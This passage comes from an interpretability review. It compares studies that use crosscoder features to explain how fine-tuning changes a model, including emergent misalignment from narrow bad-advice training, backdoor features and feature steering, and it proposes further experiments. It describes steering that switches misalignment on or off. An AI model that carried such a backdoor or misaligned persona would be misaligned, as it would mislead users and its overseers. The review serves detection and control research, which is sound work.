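Their null result doesn't rule out modest effects. Suppose each of the 100 comparisons is a problem that the model gets right or wrong, and the two ablations give different outcomes on 20 of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about 4.5 percentage points, and the true difference would have to be about 12.5 points for the experiment to detect it 80% of the time. If the training had improved the model's accuracy by only 5 points, the experiment would probably miss the effect of removing everything behind that improvement.

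### Why the results differ

The main studies differ in several respects at once:

| Study | What separates the siblings | How the researchers chose features | Intervention | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Narrow bad advice or code | Activation shift, then steering effect | Steering both ways | The other shifted features | Ten features control misalignment |
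| Vetter and colleagues | Harmful or sound advice | Activation shift, then label | Steering both ways | Random features from the same pool | One candidate in five produces misalignment |
| *BLOCK-EM* | Narrow bad advice | Activation shift, then steering both ways | Penalty during training | Training without the penalty | 93% less misalignment, but it can return |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | A backdoor | Large shift in at least two backdoors | Steering both ways | Two other directions | Strong effects, which vary by behaviour |
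| Minder and colleagues | Broad chat training | Relative decoder norm | Adding features in bulk | Lower-ranked features | 50% of the early gap against 6% |
| Fujisawa and Kondo | Mathematics training | High ν | Ablation | Random change of matched magnitude | No detectable difference |

How the studies selected features explains much of the disagreement between their positive and negative results. The misalignment studies started with features that showed an asymmetry, then narrowed the list by steering effect or by a label related to the behaviour. Fujisawa and Kondo tested features because they were specific to one model, and found almost no effect. The closest equivalent in the other studies is Vetter and colleagues' random control, which consisted of features with a strong asymmetry and no further selection. It also had almost no effect.

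The kind of training probably matters too. Every example of bad advice rewards the same general tendency, so strengthening one existing persona feature is an efficient way to fit the data. Mathematics draws on many skills that the base model already has, and training may adjust each of them a little. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports evidence of this kind. Blocking training from changing the features that a reasoning model shares with its base kept the model from learning to reason, while blocking changes to base-only features left its reasoning intact. In *The Pattern Holds*, an informal newsletter, Blackwell describes a similar pattern in a model fine-tuned on the writings of Marcus Aurelius. Most features specific to the fine-tuned model had no causal effect, and the model differed from its base mainly in how strongly it used shared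 features. In their refusal test, Galichin and colleagues also found old features responding to new inputs.

Reinforcement learning by itself does not seem to be the obstacle. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, used dedicated feature crosscoders to study Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning had taught it to call software tools. They report that a compact set of features specific to the trained model mediates this ability. A tool call has a fixed format that the model either produces or doesn't, so one feature could plausibly switch it on. A single feature is unlikely to switch on the ability to solve a mathematics problem in the same way.

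The interventions also differ: most of the evidence for persona and backdoor features comes from steering, while Fujisawa and Kondo used ablation, which is a harder test to pass. The closest equivalent for persona features is Arditi and Chen's ablation, which lowered misalignment but had no matched control.

Two experiments would make the comparison fairer. One is to steer Qwen3-4B with its high-ν features, ranked by their effect on mathematics, to see whether a few of them matter. The other is to ablate the persona features alongside features with similar activations and an equally large shift from the benign sibling.

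Researchers can also directly measure how a feature's effects differ between models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this for checkpoints from a model's original training. At each checkpoint, it estimates how much zeroing each crosscoder feature would change a score for the correct answer. It then compares these effects across checkpoints instead of relying on decoder norms alone. Applied to siblings, this method would identify features that affect one model's score more than the other's, including features that fire equally often in both.
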